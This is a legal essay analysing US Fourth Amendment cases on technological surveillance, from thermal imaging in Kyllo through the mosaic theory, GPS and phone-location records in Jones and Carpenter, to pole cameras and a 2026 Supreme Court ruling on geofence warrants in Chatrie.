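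He also argued that a crude device may reveal more than a sophisticated one. Elliott's imager might show the hour at which "the lady of the house takes her daily sauna and bath", while a better device might show only that someone left a closet light on. If the law protected only intimate details, judges would have to decide which household activities counted as intimate, and an officer could not know before switching on the device whether he needed a warrant.

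Scalia also wanted the rule to cover future devices, because a Justice Department programme was already developing radar and ultrasound equipment to detect people through walls. Elliott had switched his device on and taken a reading, so the majority could find an actual search in his crude measurement and use the more powerful devices only to explain why the rule should be broad. This reconciles the opinion with *Karo*, where White had said that the mere potential for an invasion of privacy is not a search, and that a police officer may carry a powerful microphone as long as it is switched off.

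### Heat outside the walls

Justice Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, distinguished between seeing through a wall and drawing conclusions from what is outside it. The imager had measured heat on the exterior of the house. He argued that heat leaving a building enters the public domain, as cooking smells do, and that a neighbour might notice it without equipment. The officers inferred from the heat that Kyllo was growing marijuana, and Stevens thought it absurd to call their reasoning a search. He would have required a warrant only for devices that gave the police "the functional equivalent of actual presence in the area being searched".

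The majority replied that a powerful microphone also picks up only the sound that leaves a house, and a satellite picks up only the light. The FBI's device in *Katz* had recorded sound waves that reached the outside of the telephone booth. Even the best thermal imagers measure heat from outside the walls, yet Stevens himself disapproved of imagers that could reveal intimate details. His point about inference could not separate the two kinds of device either, because officers would also have to interpret the output of a through-the-wall radar.

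Stevens replied that he had said only that an inference is not itself a search, not that it could make a search lawful. Scalia, writing for the majority, agreed that an inference is not a search but said that the measurement was. The majority has the better argument here, because if the sensor's location decided whether there was a search, the police could learn almost anything about a home as long as they stayed outside it.

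Stevens was more persuasive about how little the imager had revealed. In *Katz*, the agents had heard what the caller said. Stevens argued that detecting warmth in part of a house was more like learning how loudly the caller was speaking. He thought that few homeowners would care if anybody noticed their escaping heat, and that those who did could install more insulation.

He also feared that the rule was too broad. He suggested that an officer with an infrared camera who saw a man carry a pizza into a house at night would have searched the home under this rule, because the officer could infer that somebody inside liked pizza. This example is weak, since an officer could learn the same thing from outside without the camera. His concern about public safety is more serious. A sensor that detected only deadly bacteria or explosives inside a house would also meet Scalia's definition, although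 the emergency exception might often excuse the police from getting a warrant.

### What happens when everybody owns the device?

The *general public use* condition is the most awkward part of the rule. Stevens complained that the majority gave no hint of how much use was enough. According to the evidence, the manufacturer had made almost a thousand units of Elliott's model and 4,000 to 5,000 of its predecessor, and there were 5,000 to 6,000 units of a competing product. Anyone could rent such a device from half a dozen national companies. But even if all these devices were in the United States, there was only about one for every 25,000 people, so thermal imaging was uncommon even though it was available to the public.

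The earlier cases don't settle which of these counts. In *Dow Chemical*, the government was helped by the fact that anyone with a plane and the right camera could take the photographs, even though very few people had either. A rented thermal imager would easily meet that standard. In *Ciraolo*, the majority relied on flights being routine, and in *Riley*, O'Connor asked how often people actually flew at that height. Scalia followed this stricter approach when he said that thermal imaging was not "routine".

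Stevens called the condition "somewhat perverse", because the threat to privacy is likely to grow as intrusive equipment becomes easier to obtain. A homeowner would lose protection as more people became able to look into the house. The condition also undermines Scalia's stated aim of preserving the privacy that people had in the eighteenth century, because a manufacturer could end the protection by cutting its prices.

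Scalia replied that Stevens's disagreement was with *Ciraolo* and declined to re-examine the matter in a case where the device was plainly uncommon. Under his phrase "at least where", the police need a warrant to use an uncommon device, but later courts have some room to require one for common devices too. In a footnote, Scalia said only that public use "may be a factor".

The condition has some merit, because it would be odd to forbid a police officer to notice what every passer-by notices, and people's reasonable expectations do change as they get used to new technology. But this defence depends on what people do with a device as well as on how many of them own it. Thermal cameras that attach to a phone now cost a few hundred dollars, and people use them to find draughts, leaks and faulty wiring in their own buildings. Even if millions of people owned one, that would not show that homeowners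 expect strangers to scan their bedroom walls. A better test would be whether members of the public routinely use the device to observe other people's homes. The Supreme Court does not appear to have settled the point since 2001.

Drones raise the same problem for the overflight cases. They are cheap and common, and they can hover much lower than the plane in *Ciraolo* flew. In *Long Lake Township v. Maxon*, a Michigan township used a drone to photograph a couple's land during a zoning dispute. The Michigan Court of Appeals held in 2021 that the township had needed a warrant, reasoning that a low-flying drone aimed at one property was different from the flights in *Ciraolo* and *Riley*. The state's supreme court ended the case in 2024 without deciding that question, holding that the township could use the photographs in a civil zoning case even if it had obtained them unlawfully. That year,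 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in *State v. McKelvey*, under the state's own constitution, that troopers needed a warrant to photograph the area around a house from a plane with a zoom lens. The Michigan appeals court and the Alaska court were both unwilling to make people's privacy at home depend on how common drones, planes or cameras are.

Courts could stop protection from shrinking by setting a fixed technical limit. *Artificial Intelligence and Fourth Amendment Searches*, a short article on a University of North Carolina law journal's website, suggests limiting warrantless images of a home to visible light and a maximum resolution. Such a limit would not change as cameras became cheaper. But the article concedes that the maximum would be arbitrary, and Scalia had already rejected a rule based on the size of the objects the police could make out.

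Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, sees a better solution in the Supreme Court's more recent opinions. In *The Many Revolutions of Carpenter* (2019), he argues that at least seven justices in *Carpenter* suggested what he calls a "rule of technological equivalence". Under this rule, using a technology is a search if the technology, or a near-future improvement to it, lets the police gather the modern equivalent of what they would learn from an act that already counts as a search. The rule is less firmly established than the one in *Kyllo*, because Ohm derives it partly from remarks that were not necessary to the decision. But as Ohm states it, the rule does not depend on whether the technology is in public use. Measuring a bedroom's warmth from the street with a thermal camera would be equivalent to going inside with a thermometer, however many people owned thermal cameras.

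## When do many lawful observations add up to a search?

In the cases about searchlights, planes and heat cameras, the justices judged each use of a device separately. That method works less well for a month of tracking, because a detective who learns little from one trip to the shops may learn a great deal from a hundred. Under the *mosaic theory*, a series of observations can together amount to a search even if each would be lawful alone.

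### Scattered records and compiled ones

Judges borrowed part of the idea from a public-records case that involved no police search. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), a CBS journalist and a press organisation wanted the FBI's file on Charles Medico, whose family company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI kept such files, known as rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. The files listed arrests, charges and convictions, most of which local courts and police had already made public. The journalists argued that Medico had almost no privacy left in facts that anyone could look up.

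Justice Stevens disagreed. He saw a great difference between a summary in one computerised clearing house and papers that somebody could gather only by visiting courthouses and police stations around the country. The effort of gathering them gave people what he called "practical obscurity". The Court held that the FBI could withhold the rap sheet under the privacy exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records.

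The decision supports the claim that a compilation can affect privacy more than its parts do. It is less helpful as a guide to police surveillance, because the justices were interpreting a statute, not the Fourth Amendment, and they kept the compilation from journalists while the FBI, which had made it, continued to use it.

### Two arguments about a month of driving

A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied similar reasoning to the police 21 years later. FBI agents and local officers suspected Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner, of dealing cocaine. They had a warrant that allowed them to put a GPS tracker on his Jeep in the District of Columbia within ten days, but they attached it in Maryland on the eleventh day, so the warrant did not cover the tracking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones* (2012), the device produced 2,000 pages of data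 over four weeks. Prosecutors used the data to connect Jones with a house where a gang kept drugs, and he received a life sentence.

The government relied on *Knotts*, in which police had used a beeper to follow a drum of chloroform. Ginsburg (2010), writing for the appeals court in *USA v. Lawrence Maynard*, replied that the beeper had tracked one journey of about 100 miles, and that the Supreme Court had expressly left the question of 24-hour surveillance undecided. He then gave two reasons why Jones had not exposed a month of his movements to the public.

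One reason was that no stranger would observe all of Jones's movements. The government said that officers could lawfully have followed him everywhere he drove. Ginsburg answered that judges should ask what a reasonable person expects others to do, rather than what they could do. He cited *Bond v. United States* (2000), in which a Border Patrol agent squeezed a bus passenger's soft bag and felt a brick of methamphetamine. The Court held that this was a search, because passengers expect other people to move their bags around in the overhead rack but not to feel for the contents. In the same way, a passer-by might follow a driver to the market but would not follow him again every day for four weeks.

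Simple arithmetic supports Ginsburg's argument. If a very attentive neighbour had a 90 percent chance of noticing each trip, independently of the others, the chance of noticing all of 100 trips would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. But the same arithmetic shows that the argument is too broad, because it covers any long series of trips, including 100 identical drives to work that reveal almost nothing. It also does little to distinguish Jones's case from *Knotts*, since hardly any stranger would follow a car for 100 miles.

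Ginsburg's other argument, that the whole reveals more than its parts, avoids both problems. A month of movements shows habits that no single trip can show. Repeated visits to a church, a bar or a bookmaker reveal more than one visit does, and a month without any visits may be revealing too. A woman's trip to a gynaecologist reveals little on its own, but it reveals more if she goes to a baby shop a few weeks later. Ginsburg called this difference "not one of degree but of kind". He had good evidence from the trial, where the prosecutor had told the jury to look for the pattern in Jones's movements.

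Ginsburg pointed out that the government often makes the same argument in "mosaic" cases, where it wants to keep harmless-looking documents secret because a foreign spy might piece them together. Orin Kerr, a law professor, named the new theory that day in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Introduces “Mosaic Theory” Of Fourth Amendment* (2010) and called the decision potentially revolutionary.

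Four judges, including future Supreme Court justice Brett Kavanaugh, wanted the full appeals court to rehear the case. Chief Judge Sentelle (2010) argued in their dissent that under *Knotts* a driver's expectation of privacy on the highway is zero, and that the "sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero".

Sentelle was wrong to add the observations up, because a pattern consists of relations between them. One stop gives the police nothing to compare, but if Jones made four stops a day for 28 days, they could compare 6,216 pairs of stops. Sentelle could still have argued that people have no right to keep such patterns private, but his arithmetic doesn't establish that.

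### Five justices and two kinds of concern

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine justices agreed that the government had searched Jones, but the majority avoided the mosaic theory. Justice Scalia wrote for five justices that the officers had conducted a search by physically intruding on Jones's property to obtain information. The Fourth Amendment protects cars as "effects," and Scalia held that *Katz* had added a privacy test to the old property rule without replacing it. On this reasoning, the length of the tracking made no difference. Scalia left the *Katz* test to govern cases in which the police track someone without touching his property.

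Justice Alito, writing for himself and three others, thought it artificial to decide the case on the attachment of a small device, and looked instead at how long the monitoring lasted. He accepted short-term monitoring of a car on public roads, but said people did not expect the police to "secretly monitor and catalogue every single movement" for a very long period. He was sure that four weeks was too long but did not say where the line fell. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion recap* (2012) pointed out that he also limited his conclusion to "most offenses", which suggests that the police might track a suspect for longer in an unusually serious investigation.

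Justice Sotomayor cast the fifth vote for Scalia's opinion and also agreed with Alito that long-term monitoring invades privacy. Her own opinion focused more on what the data reveal. She thought that even short-term monitoring needed careful attention, because a GPS record can show a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer. She would ask whether people expect the government to record and combine their movements in a way that discloses their beliefs and sexual habits.

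These approaches can give opposite answers. Suppose the police track one driver for four weeks and learn only that he goes to work and comes home. They track another for an afternoon and learn that she saw a cancer specialist and then a divorce lawyer. The commuter has the stronger claim to protection under Alito's reasoning, and the patient has the stronger claim under Sotomayor's. Of Ginsburg's two points, Alito's opinion is closer to the one about what strangers actually do, and Sotomayor's is closer to the one about what the whole reveals.

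Five justices had therefore accepted a privacy argument about long-term tracking, but in separate opinions that did not bind lower courts. When prosecutors tried Jones again, they used location records from his phone instead. Scalia's rule offered no protection against this, because the police can obtain phone records without touching the suspect's property. The jury could not agree, and Jones later pleaded guilty in return for a 15-year sentence.

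### What made phone records different

The Supreme Court considered the phone-record question in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). In 2011, police arrested four men for robbing Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores around Detroit. One confessed, identified 15 accomplices and gave the FBI some of their phone numbers. Prosecutors then obtained court orders for the location records of several suspects, including Timothy Carpenter. The statute they used required only reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to the investigation, a much lower standard than probable cause.

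A phone connects to nearby masts several times a minute, and the phone company stores a record of which mast and sector it used. The U.S. Supreme Court counted 12,898 location points for Carpenter over 127 days, an average of 101 a day. Those points placed his phone near four of the robberies. Seven accomplices also testified against him, and he was sentenced to more than 100 years.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a five-to-four majority, held that the government had conducted a search. He wrote that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their physical movements. But in a footnote that Ohm quotes, Roberts limited the holding to seven days of records and left open whether the police could obtain records for a shorter period without a warrant. The number seems to come from one of the two court orders in the case, which asked Sprint for seven days of records, although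 Sprint produced only two days' worth. Roberts did not explain why seven days should matter more than five or ten.

He emphasized three features of the records. They were detailed, since people carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters, where a car cannot go. They let the police find out where someone had been in the past, because companies kept them for up to five years. And they covered practically everyone, with about 400 million devices in the United States.

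The claim about detail had the weakest factual support. Justice Kennedy pointed out in dissent that the records placed a phone somewhere within a dozen to several hundred city blocks, whereas GPS can be accurate to about 15 feet. On their own, such records could rarely show which doctor Carpenter had visited. Roberts replied that prosecutors had found them precise enough to tell the jury that Carpenter was "right where the . . . robbery was". He added that the technology was improving and that, following *Kyllo*, the rule had to account for better systems to come.

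The ability to look into the past is a stronger reason. Officers can choose a suspect today and find out where he was on a day when nobody suspected him. Human detectives could not have done this on any police budget unless they had already been following everyone, so for practical purposes the capability was new in kind. The GPS tracker in *Jones*, by contrast, did roughly what a very large team of officers might have done. Coverage matters because the police can look back at any suspect's movements only if the companies have been recording everybody's.

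Kennedy's best objection was that the majority had singled out location. The government could still obtain a record of every credit card purchase and phone call a person made over months or years, which may reveal as much about health, religion and politics as a list of neighbourhoods does. Roberts answered partly that phones create location records automatically and that nobody can take part in modern life without a phone. But people may not be able to avoid banks much more easily. Ohm expects courts to extend the reasoning to very large collections of bank and dialling records, even though Roberts said he was leaving the earlier cases on such records undisturbed.

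Roberts also called the decision narrow. He did not rule on live phone tracking, lists of every phone connected to a particular mast, or investigations involving national security. He also did not question "conventional surveillance techniques and tools, such as security cameras". Lower-court judges have since disagreed about what that phrase includes.

### How lower courts divided

The footnote about seven days left judges to decide how to treat shorter periods. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* (2021), a survey in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, describes several disagreements. In *People v. Edwards*, the judge compared two days of phone records to a single snapshot of someone on the street and found no search. In *People v. Simpson*, the judge thought the difference between three days and seven was too small to matter and found that there had been a search. Courts also disagreed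 about live tracking. In *Sims v. State*, a Texas court held that less than three hours of it was not a search. Washington's supreme court held in *State v. Muhammad* that locating a phone this way was a search no matter how briefly it lasted.

Cameras on utility poles divided courts in a similar way. A single camera can watch the front of a suspect's house for months, which officers in a parked car could seldom do without attracting attention. Chen (2020), in *Defining the Privacies of Life*, found that judges in the year after *Carpenter* mostly treated these devices as conventional security cameras. A federal court in Wisconsin did so in *United States v. Kay* and *United States v. Tirado*, reasoning that the police had used pole cameras for decades and that a fixed camera reveals less about a person's life than a phone does. But the Colorado Court of Appeals held in *People v. Tafoya*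 (2019) that officers had conducted a search by recording a man's property, including the area behind his privacy fence, for more than three months. Colorado's supreme court agreed in 2021.

Three federal appeals courts then reached three different results within a year.

| Case | Surveillance | Duration | Was it a search? | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) | Planes photographing most of the city by day | Six-month programme, with images normally kept for 45 days | Yes | 8–7 |
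| *United States v. Tuggle* (2021) | Three fixed cameras aimed at a suspect's home and its surroundings | About 18 months | No | 3–0 |
| *United States v. Moore-Bush* (2022) | Hidden pole cameras facing a house | Eight months | No majority | 3–3 |

The Baltimore planes could photograph about 90 percent of the city at once, taking roughly one image a second, in which a person appeared only as a dot. The city argued that because the planes did not fly at night, officers could follow a dot for only part of a day and could not link it to the same person's dot the next morning. Chief Judge Gregory, writing for the majority, rejected this argument because most people start and end the day at home, so an analyst who sees where a dot stops in the evening can often pick it up again. The police could also compare the images with street cameras and licence-plate readers. The main dissent, by Judge Wilkinson,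 treated the programme as short-term observation of public places, which the Supreme Court had long allowed.

In *Tuggle*, officers investigating a methamphetamine ring in Illinois had used cameras to watch a suspect's home for a year and a half. The judges held that using the cameras was not a search, either at any one moment or over the whole period. They noted that the Supreme Court had never required lower courts to adopt the mosaic theory. Unlike phone records, the footage did not show where the suspect went away from home or cover a time before officers suspected him. But the judges were uneasy about the result and worried about a future in which cameras recorded people almost everywhere.

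The judges in *Moore-Bush* disagreed about how to read *Carpenter*. Agents investigating illegal sales of guns and drugs had spent eight months using a pole camera to watch the house that Nia Moore-Bush shared with her mother. Chief Judge Barron and two colleagues found that this was a search because no passer-by could take in everything that happened outside a house over that time. Judge Lynch and two others disagreed because a pole camera was a conventional tool that covered one place and recorded events as they happened. *United States v. Moore-Bush* (2023), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that all six still allowed prosecutors to use the footage. Barron's group relied on the good-faith exception, under which evidence is admissible if officers reasonably followed the law as it stood when they acted, because an earlier decision of the same court had permitted pole cameras.

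The judges attached more importance to breadth, meaning whether the police could follow people from place to place, than to duration. The Baltimore police could follow a dot continuously only during daylight and lost, while the officers in *Tuggle* watched for 18 months and won. This emphasis on breadth fits Roberts's phrase about the whole of a person's movements, but it undervalues what a fixed camera can reveal. A year and a half of footage of one front door may show who visits, who stays overnight and when the family goes away. The area around a home also has stronger legal protection than a public road.

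The *Harvard Law Review* comment criticises Barron from the opposite direction, for relying too much on duration. A network of cameras might record each house for only a few minutes but still let the police follow someone from a porch to a friend's garden and on to work. A rule based on how many days each camera recorded would not cover this. The risk is real, although the agents in *Moore-Bush* had pointed their cameras at only one house.

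In *The Aftermath of Carpenter* (2022), law professor Matthew Tokson studied more than 800 federal and state judgments that cited *Carpenter* between June 2018 and March 2021. He found that three considerations most influenced the rulings: how revealing the information was, how much of it the police had obtained, and whether the suspect had disclosed it automatically or by choice. The total overstates how many judges had to decide whether a search had occurred, because a judgment may mention *Carpenter* in passing or rest on the good-faith exception. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* counted only 15 Fourth Amendment cases that had used the word "mosaic" by late March 2021, so judges were evidently willing to consider the quantity of information without adopting the theory by name.

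### Can judges make the theory work?

Kerr named the theory and later became its leading critic. In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2012) explained that courts traditionally divide an investigation into steps and ask whether each step is a search. If an officer moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down, a court considers the two acts separately. The rules about warrants and excluding evidence rely on the same method, so a judge who adds the steps together would have to rework those rules too.

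He expected that courts would be unable to answer the practical questions. Judges would have to decide how long surveillance must last before it becomes a search, which tools count towards the total, and which observations to group together. Suppose a city detective tracks a man's car for five days, a federal agent films his house for ten, and another officer obtains two days of his phone records a month later. A court would have to decide whether this is one mosaic or three, and whether the gap or the change of agency matters. Officers would also struggle to write a specific enough warrant for a collection that does not yet exist.

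The Justice Department had raised similar objections in 2011, when it asked the Supreme Court to take Jones's case. It warned that going through a suspect's rubbish every day for six weeks, or reading years of his bank statements, might become a search at some undefined point, although the Court had allowed both practices. Officers might not know they needed a warrant until a judge ruled afterwards. Kerr reports that, soon after *Jones*, the FBI's general counsel told law students that the justices' separate opinions were causing turmoil inside the bureau.

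Alito had offered a partial answer in *Jones*, where he said that officers who are unsure can always apply for a warrant. This helps when they already have probable cause. The Justice Department had earlier argued that agents often use trackers to follow up tips, before they have enough evidence for a warrant. Requiring one would hinder those investigations, but the Fourth Amendment creates the same difficulty whenever a court classifies an investigative method as a search.

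Judges also set fairly arbitrary time limits elsewhere in criminal procedure. The Supreme Court has held that someone arrested without a warrant should generally have a magistrate review the grounds within 48 hours. It has also held that police who stop questioning a suspect because he asks for a lawyer may try again once he has been out of custody for 14 days. Nobody can show that 14 days is the right number, but officers can follow the rule. A fixed limit would answer Kerr's question about duration, if the Supreme Court were willing to set one, but judges would still have to decide how to group observations from different tools.

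Kerr's predictions have had mixed success. The conflicting decisions about two and three days of phone records are the kind of confusion he expected. He feared that technology would become obsolete before courts settled the rules for it, but the police still use phone records, GPS trackers and pole cameras. He also argued that the theory would discourage legislatures from writing better privacy laws. That claim is harder to test because nobody knows what laws they would have passed without it.

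Other scholars share the concern about accumulation but would drop the case-by-case counting. David Gray and Danielle Citron propose that courts ask whether a technology could support broad, indiscriminate surveillance, considering its abilities, scale and what it costs to use. If it could, any use of it would be a search. Kerr himself has suggested a similar approach since *Carpenter*, called the "Source Rule", under which the police conduct a search if they learn any fact from a type of record that *Carpenter* protects. These are records that could not have existed before digital technology, that people create without a meaningful choice, and that tend to reveal an intimate picture of someone's life.

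*The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* favours a compromise that it finds in *Carpenter*. A court would first ask whether a type of data could reveal the private details of a life if the police collected enough of it, and then whether they had collected enough in the case before it. This test focuses on the nature of the data, but courts must still decide at the second step how long is too long. In *Sims*, the Texas judges accepted that live phone tracking could invade privacy and still had to decide whether three hours was too short to count as a search.

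Washington's supreme court avoided that difficulty in *Muhammad* by not counting hours. Under its rule, a single reading of a phone's position is a search even if the police learn almost nothing from it, although the court excused the police in that case because they faced an emergency. The rule is much easier for an officer to follow, but it abandons the central claim of the mosaic theory. The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view of quantity in *Chatrie*.

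## Does using a small part of a large power count?

In *Chatrie v. United States*, the justices faced the question of quantity directly, because the police had obtained records of only about two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements. On 20 May 2019, a man with a gun robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and security footage told the police that he had come from the corner of a neighbouring church, apparently talking on a phone, but they could find out nothing more. On 14 June they applied for a *geofence warrant*, which orders a company to hand over data about the phones that were near a place at a particular time. Police usually identify a suspect before they investigate that person's movements, but a geofence warrant lets them look for a suspect by examining the movements of everyone whose phone was nearby.

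Google could comply because of a service called Location History, which more than 500 million users had switched on. It recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, even when the owner was not using it. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

### From 19 phones to three names

The magistrate approved a search in three steps.

| Step | Data from Google | Users |
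|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anonymous locations within 150 metres of the credit union, from 4:20 to 5:20 p.m. | 19 |
| 2 | Anonymous locations anywhere, from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m. | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 |

One of the three was Chatrie. His phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area right after it.

The warrant gave officers almost no guidance on how to choose the nine users or the three. Under it, they would "attempt to narrow down the list" using what they knew about the crime. Justice Jackson pointed out that the officers had first asked for further data and account details on all 19 users, and narrowed their request only because Google insisted.

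The trial judge thought the warrant was plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on it in good faith. On appeal, a panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, ruled that obtaining two hours of data was not a search. The full court then split seven to seven on that point. On 29 June 2026, six members of the Supreme Court held that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five of them, and Justice Gorsuch reached the same result for different reasons.

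### A sharper record than Carpenter's

Kagan began with *Carpenter*, in which the Court had treated obtaining seven days of phone-mast records as a search, and found Google's records more revealing. The masts placed Carpenter within a sector of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles, while Location History placed Chatrie within about 20 metres. If that means a circle with a 20-metre radius, the smallest of Carpenter's sectors was about 260 times as large. Location History could also estimate which floor of a building a phone was on, and it commonly took 720 readings a day, compared with an average of 101 for Carpenter.

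These figures show why a limit set in days would soon be out of date. One day of Location History contains about as many readings as a week of Carpenter's records (720 against 707), so a seven-day limit designed for one technology would let the police learn far more from the next. Kagan did not make this calculation, but it supports her conclusion.

### Why two hours was enough

The government hardly disputed the comparison. It mainly argued that tracking someone's movements for two hours reveals too little about their life to count as a search. One stop at a doctor's office, for instance, does not show why the patient went. The government also relied on *Knotts*, in which the Court allowed officers to use a beeper while following a car for hours.

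Kagan answered with Justice Sotomayor's point from *Jones*, that even a short record can be very revealing. With Location History, the police can pick a clinic or a political rally and see who was there. The facts gave her some support. At the second step, the police obtained the movements of nine users, three of whom had travelled to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital. This shows that two hours of data can expose private matters, but not that they usually do.

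Kagan also denied that protection begins only once an intrusion "goes too far". She cited *Katz*, where the FBI's recordings lasted just 18 minutes, and *Kyllo*, which protected even trivial details of a home. These comparisons assume part of what she needed to prove. The whole interior of a home is private, but *Carpenter* recognised an expectation of privacy in "the whole" of a person's movements, and two hours are not the whole. Kagan described the expectation as one of privacy in phone-location information, which covers any amount, but this broader description needs its own justification.

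In her argument about the database, Kagan worried that the government could reach all of a user's movements and had "a virtual panopticon" at its disposal. Twenty-five days after the robbery, the police chose two hours from a continuous record. Those hours were available only because Google had been recording all the others. Being able to pick out the few useful hours makes the government's power more convenient for the police but does little to limit it.

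Gorsuch asked the majority why two hours of digital tracking should invade Chatrie's privacy when an officer could lawfully have tailed him for as long. As in *Carpenter*, the difference is that an officer cannot go back in time and tail someone who was not yet a suspect.

In *Chatrie*, the search took place when the police acquired the data. Kagan did not hold that having such a power is itself a search, and the Court had said in *Karo* that the mere potential to invade privacy is not enough. The size of the power helps a court decide what kind of act the acquisition was, but the amount of data the police took makes no difference.

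The government weakened its case at oral argument by conceding that tracking someone into a private home would "probably" be a search, even for two hours, though it said this did not matter because Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that officers cannot know in advance what they will find, so whether they are conducting a search cannot depend on the result. That is a good practical reason for a single rule, but it is hard to reconcile with *Karo*, where whether there was a search depended on whether the beeper revealed something inside a house. Justice Alito, dissenting, would have followed *Karo* by excluding readings from private places and keeping the rest.

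### What remains of the mosaic theory

The mosaic theory would have required Kagan to add up hours, and she refused. In a footnote, she listed the problems a time limit would create. If the police could have six hours of data without a warrant, could an officer request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? Would federal and state investigators get six hours each? Kerr had raised similar questions in 2012 as objections to the mosaic theory, but Kagan used them to extend protection to even the shortest record.

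She nevertheless kept the idea behind the theory, that a compilation can threaten privacy more than its separate parts do, but she applied it to Google's whole database rather than to the small extract in the police file. Courts therefore no longer have to decide how many hours of these records are too many, but they may have to decide how complete a database must be before taking anything from it is a search. That question was easy for Google's database, which had a reading every two minutes, indoors and out, but it would be much harder for a town with ten roadside cameras.

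Lower courts will have to change their habits. *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (Dorf on Law, 2020) reports a preliminary count of 139 opinions that applied *Carpenter* to a new question about searches. Judges accepted that the amount of data mattered in 71 of them and rejected the idea in none. The New York decision in *People v. Edwards*, which treated two days of phone records as only a snapshot, is now very hard to defend.

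Live tracking is less clear. Officers who track a phone for the next three hours must choose their target in advance and are not selecting from a stored record, so Kagan's argument about the database does not apply to them, but her broader statement that people can expect privacy in their phone's location still covers them.

### The case for a narrower rule

Alito would have kept *Carpenter*'s seven-day threshold. He argued that two hours of location data could not produce the all-encompassing record that had troubled the Court in 2018. He added that the geofence was centred on a credit union, a public place. It also covered a church, but Chatrie had claimed no privacy interest there and could not rely on other people's. Justice Barrett agreed with Alito on these points.

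Kagan replied that the geofence did not restrict the data at the second step, which followed users wherever they went. Besides, the warrant had set the boundaries. If the police were not conducting a search, they would not need a warrant and would not have to draw a small circle.

The dissenters' other main argument was that Chatrie had chosen to use Location History. Nobody can use a mobile phone without creating mast records, but only about a third of Google's account holders had turned on Location History, and phones worked without it. Kagan answered that Google had prompted users repeatedly and had warned owners of Android phones that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not say in the prompt how often it would record their position or how precisely. She added that almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending email and storing photographs,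 requires them to opt in to something.

The government had suggested that the case would be much closer if 80 percent of account holders used the service. Kagan asked whether people would then lose their protection when a popular feature went out of fashion. This is the reverse of the problem in *Kyllo*, where homeowners might lose protection as a police device became more popular.

Alito was more persuasive about where the new rule would stop. He asked whether the police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, which may reveal as much as location does. The majority left the older decision on bank records in place and did not say how to classify these newer records. Barrett, who wrote separately, did not dispute *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements that he had voluntarily disclosed to Google.

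Alito also complained, this time with Justice Thomas, that the Court should not have decided the question. In July 2025, Google began storing Location History on users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Chatrie would probably lose anyway under the good-faith exception. Kagan replied that the Fourth Circuit was free to reconsider that exception. Still, if Google is right about its new system, the decision will matter mostly for other kinds of surveillance.

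### Gorsuch's electronic diary

Gorsuch avoided the argument about duration by treating the records as Chatrie's property. The Fourth Amendment protects a person's "effects", which he understood to mean almost any personal property. Google called the data the user's information in its agreement, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it from Google's servers. Virginia law also treats computer data as property. Gorsuch concluded that the government searched Chatrie's effects when it made Google look through them, and again when officers examined the results. On this view, reading even one page of a diary is a search.

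Alito objected that the police had received a spreadsheet of facts about Chatrie's whereabouts rather than the files themselves, and that nobody owns historical facts. On his view, if Chatrie had written a memoir, the police could have asked his proofreader whether it placed him at the credit union. Gorsuch's approach is also limited when applied to other tools, because its protection depends on the user's rights over the data. A driver, for example, has no comparable right to edit or delete a roadside camera's photograph of his car.

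### The questions for other courts

The majority sent the case back for the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the police had shown probable cause at each step and whether the warrant was specific enough. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have found the second and third steps unlawful because the officers chose whom to investigate further without returning to the magistrate. The justices did not change the rule that police may search without a warrant in an emergency.

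Other judges have been strict about similar warrants. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in 2024 that geofence warrants were unconstitutional. According to Cushing (2026), in *Another Federal Judge Says Cell Tower Dumps Are Unconstitutional*, that decision led a Mississippi judge to refuse four FBI requests for lists of the phones connected to particular cell towers. A second judge upheld the refusal in August 2026. If other courts agree, calling an act a search could in practice prohibit it, because no warrant would be specific enough.

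No federal appeals court appears to have applied *Chatrie* to a different surveillance tool by early December 2026. The closest cases involve automated licence-plate readers, roadside cameras that photograph passing cars and store the results in a searchable database. Shortly before *Chatrie*, the Fifth Circuit held in *United States v. Porter* that police use of one was not a search. The Fifth Circuit heard argument in another plate-reader case in October. In *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026), a federal trial judge in Virginia noted that courts had almost uniformly reached the same conclusion as *Porter*. *Schmidt* was before the Fourth Circuit in July, according to WV MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026), so the Fourth Circuit may have to apply *Chatrie* to both phones and cars.

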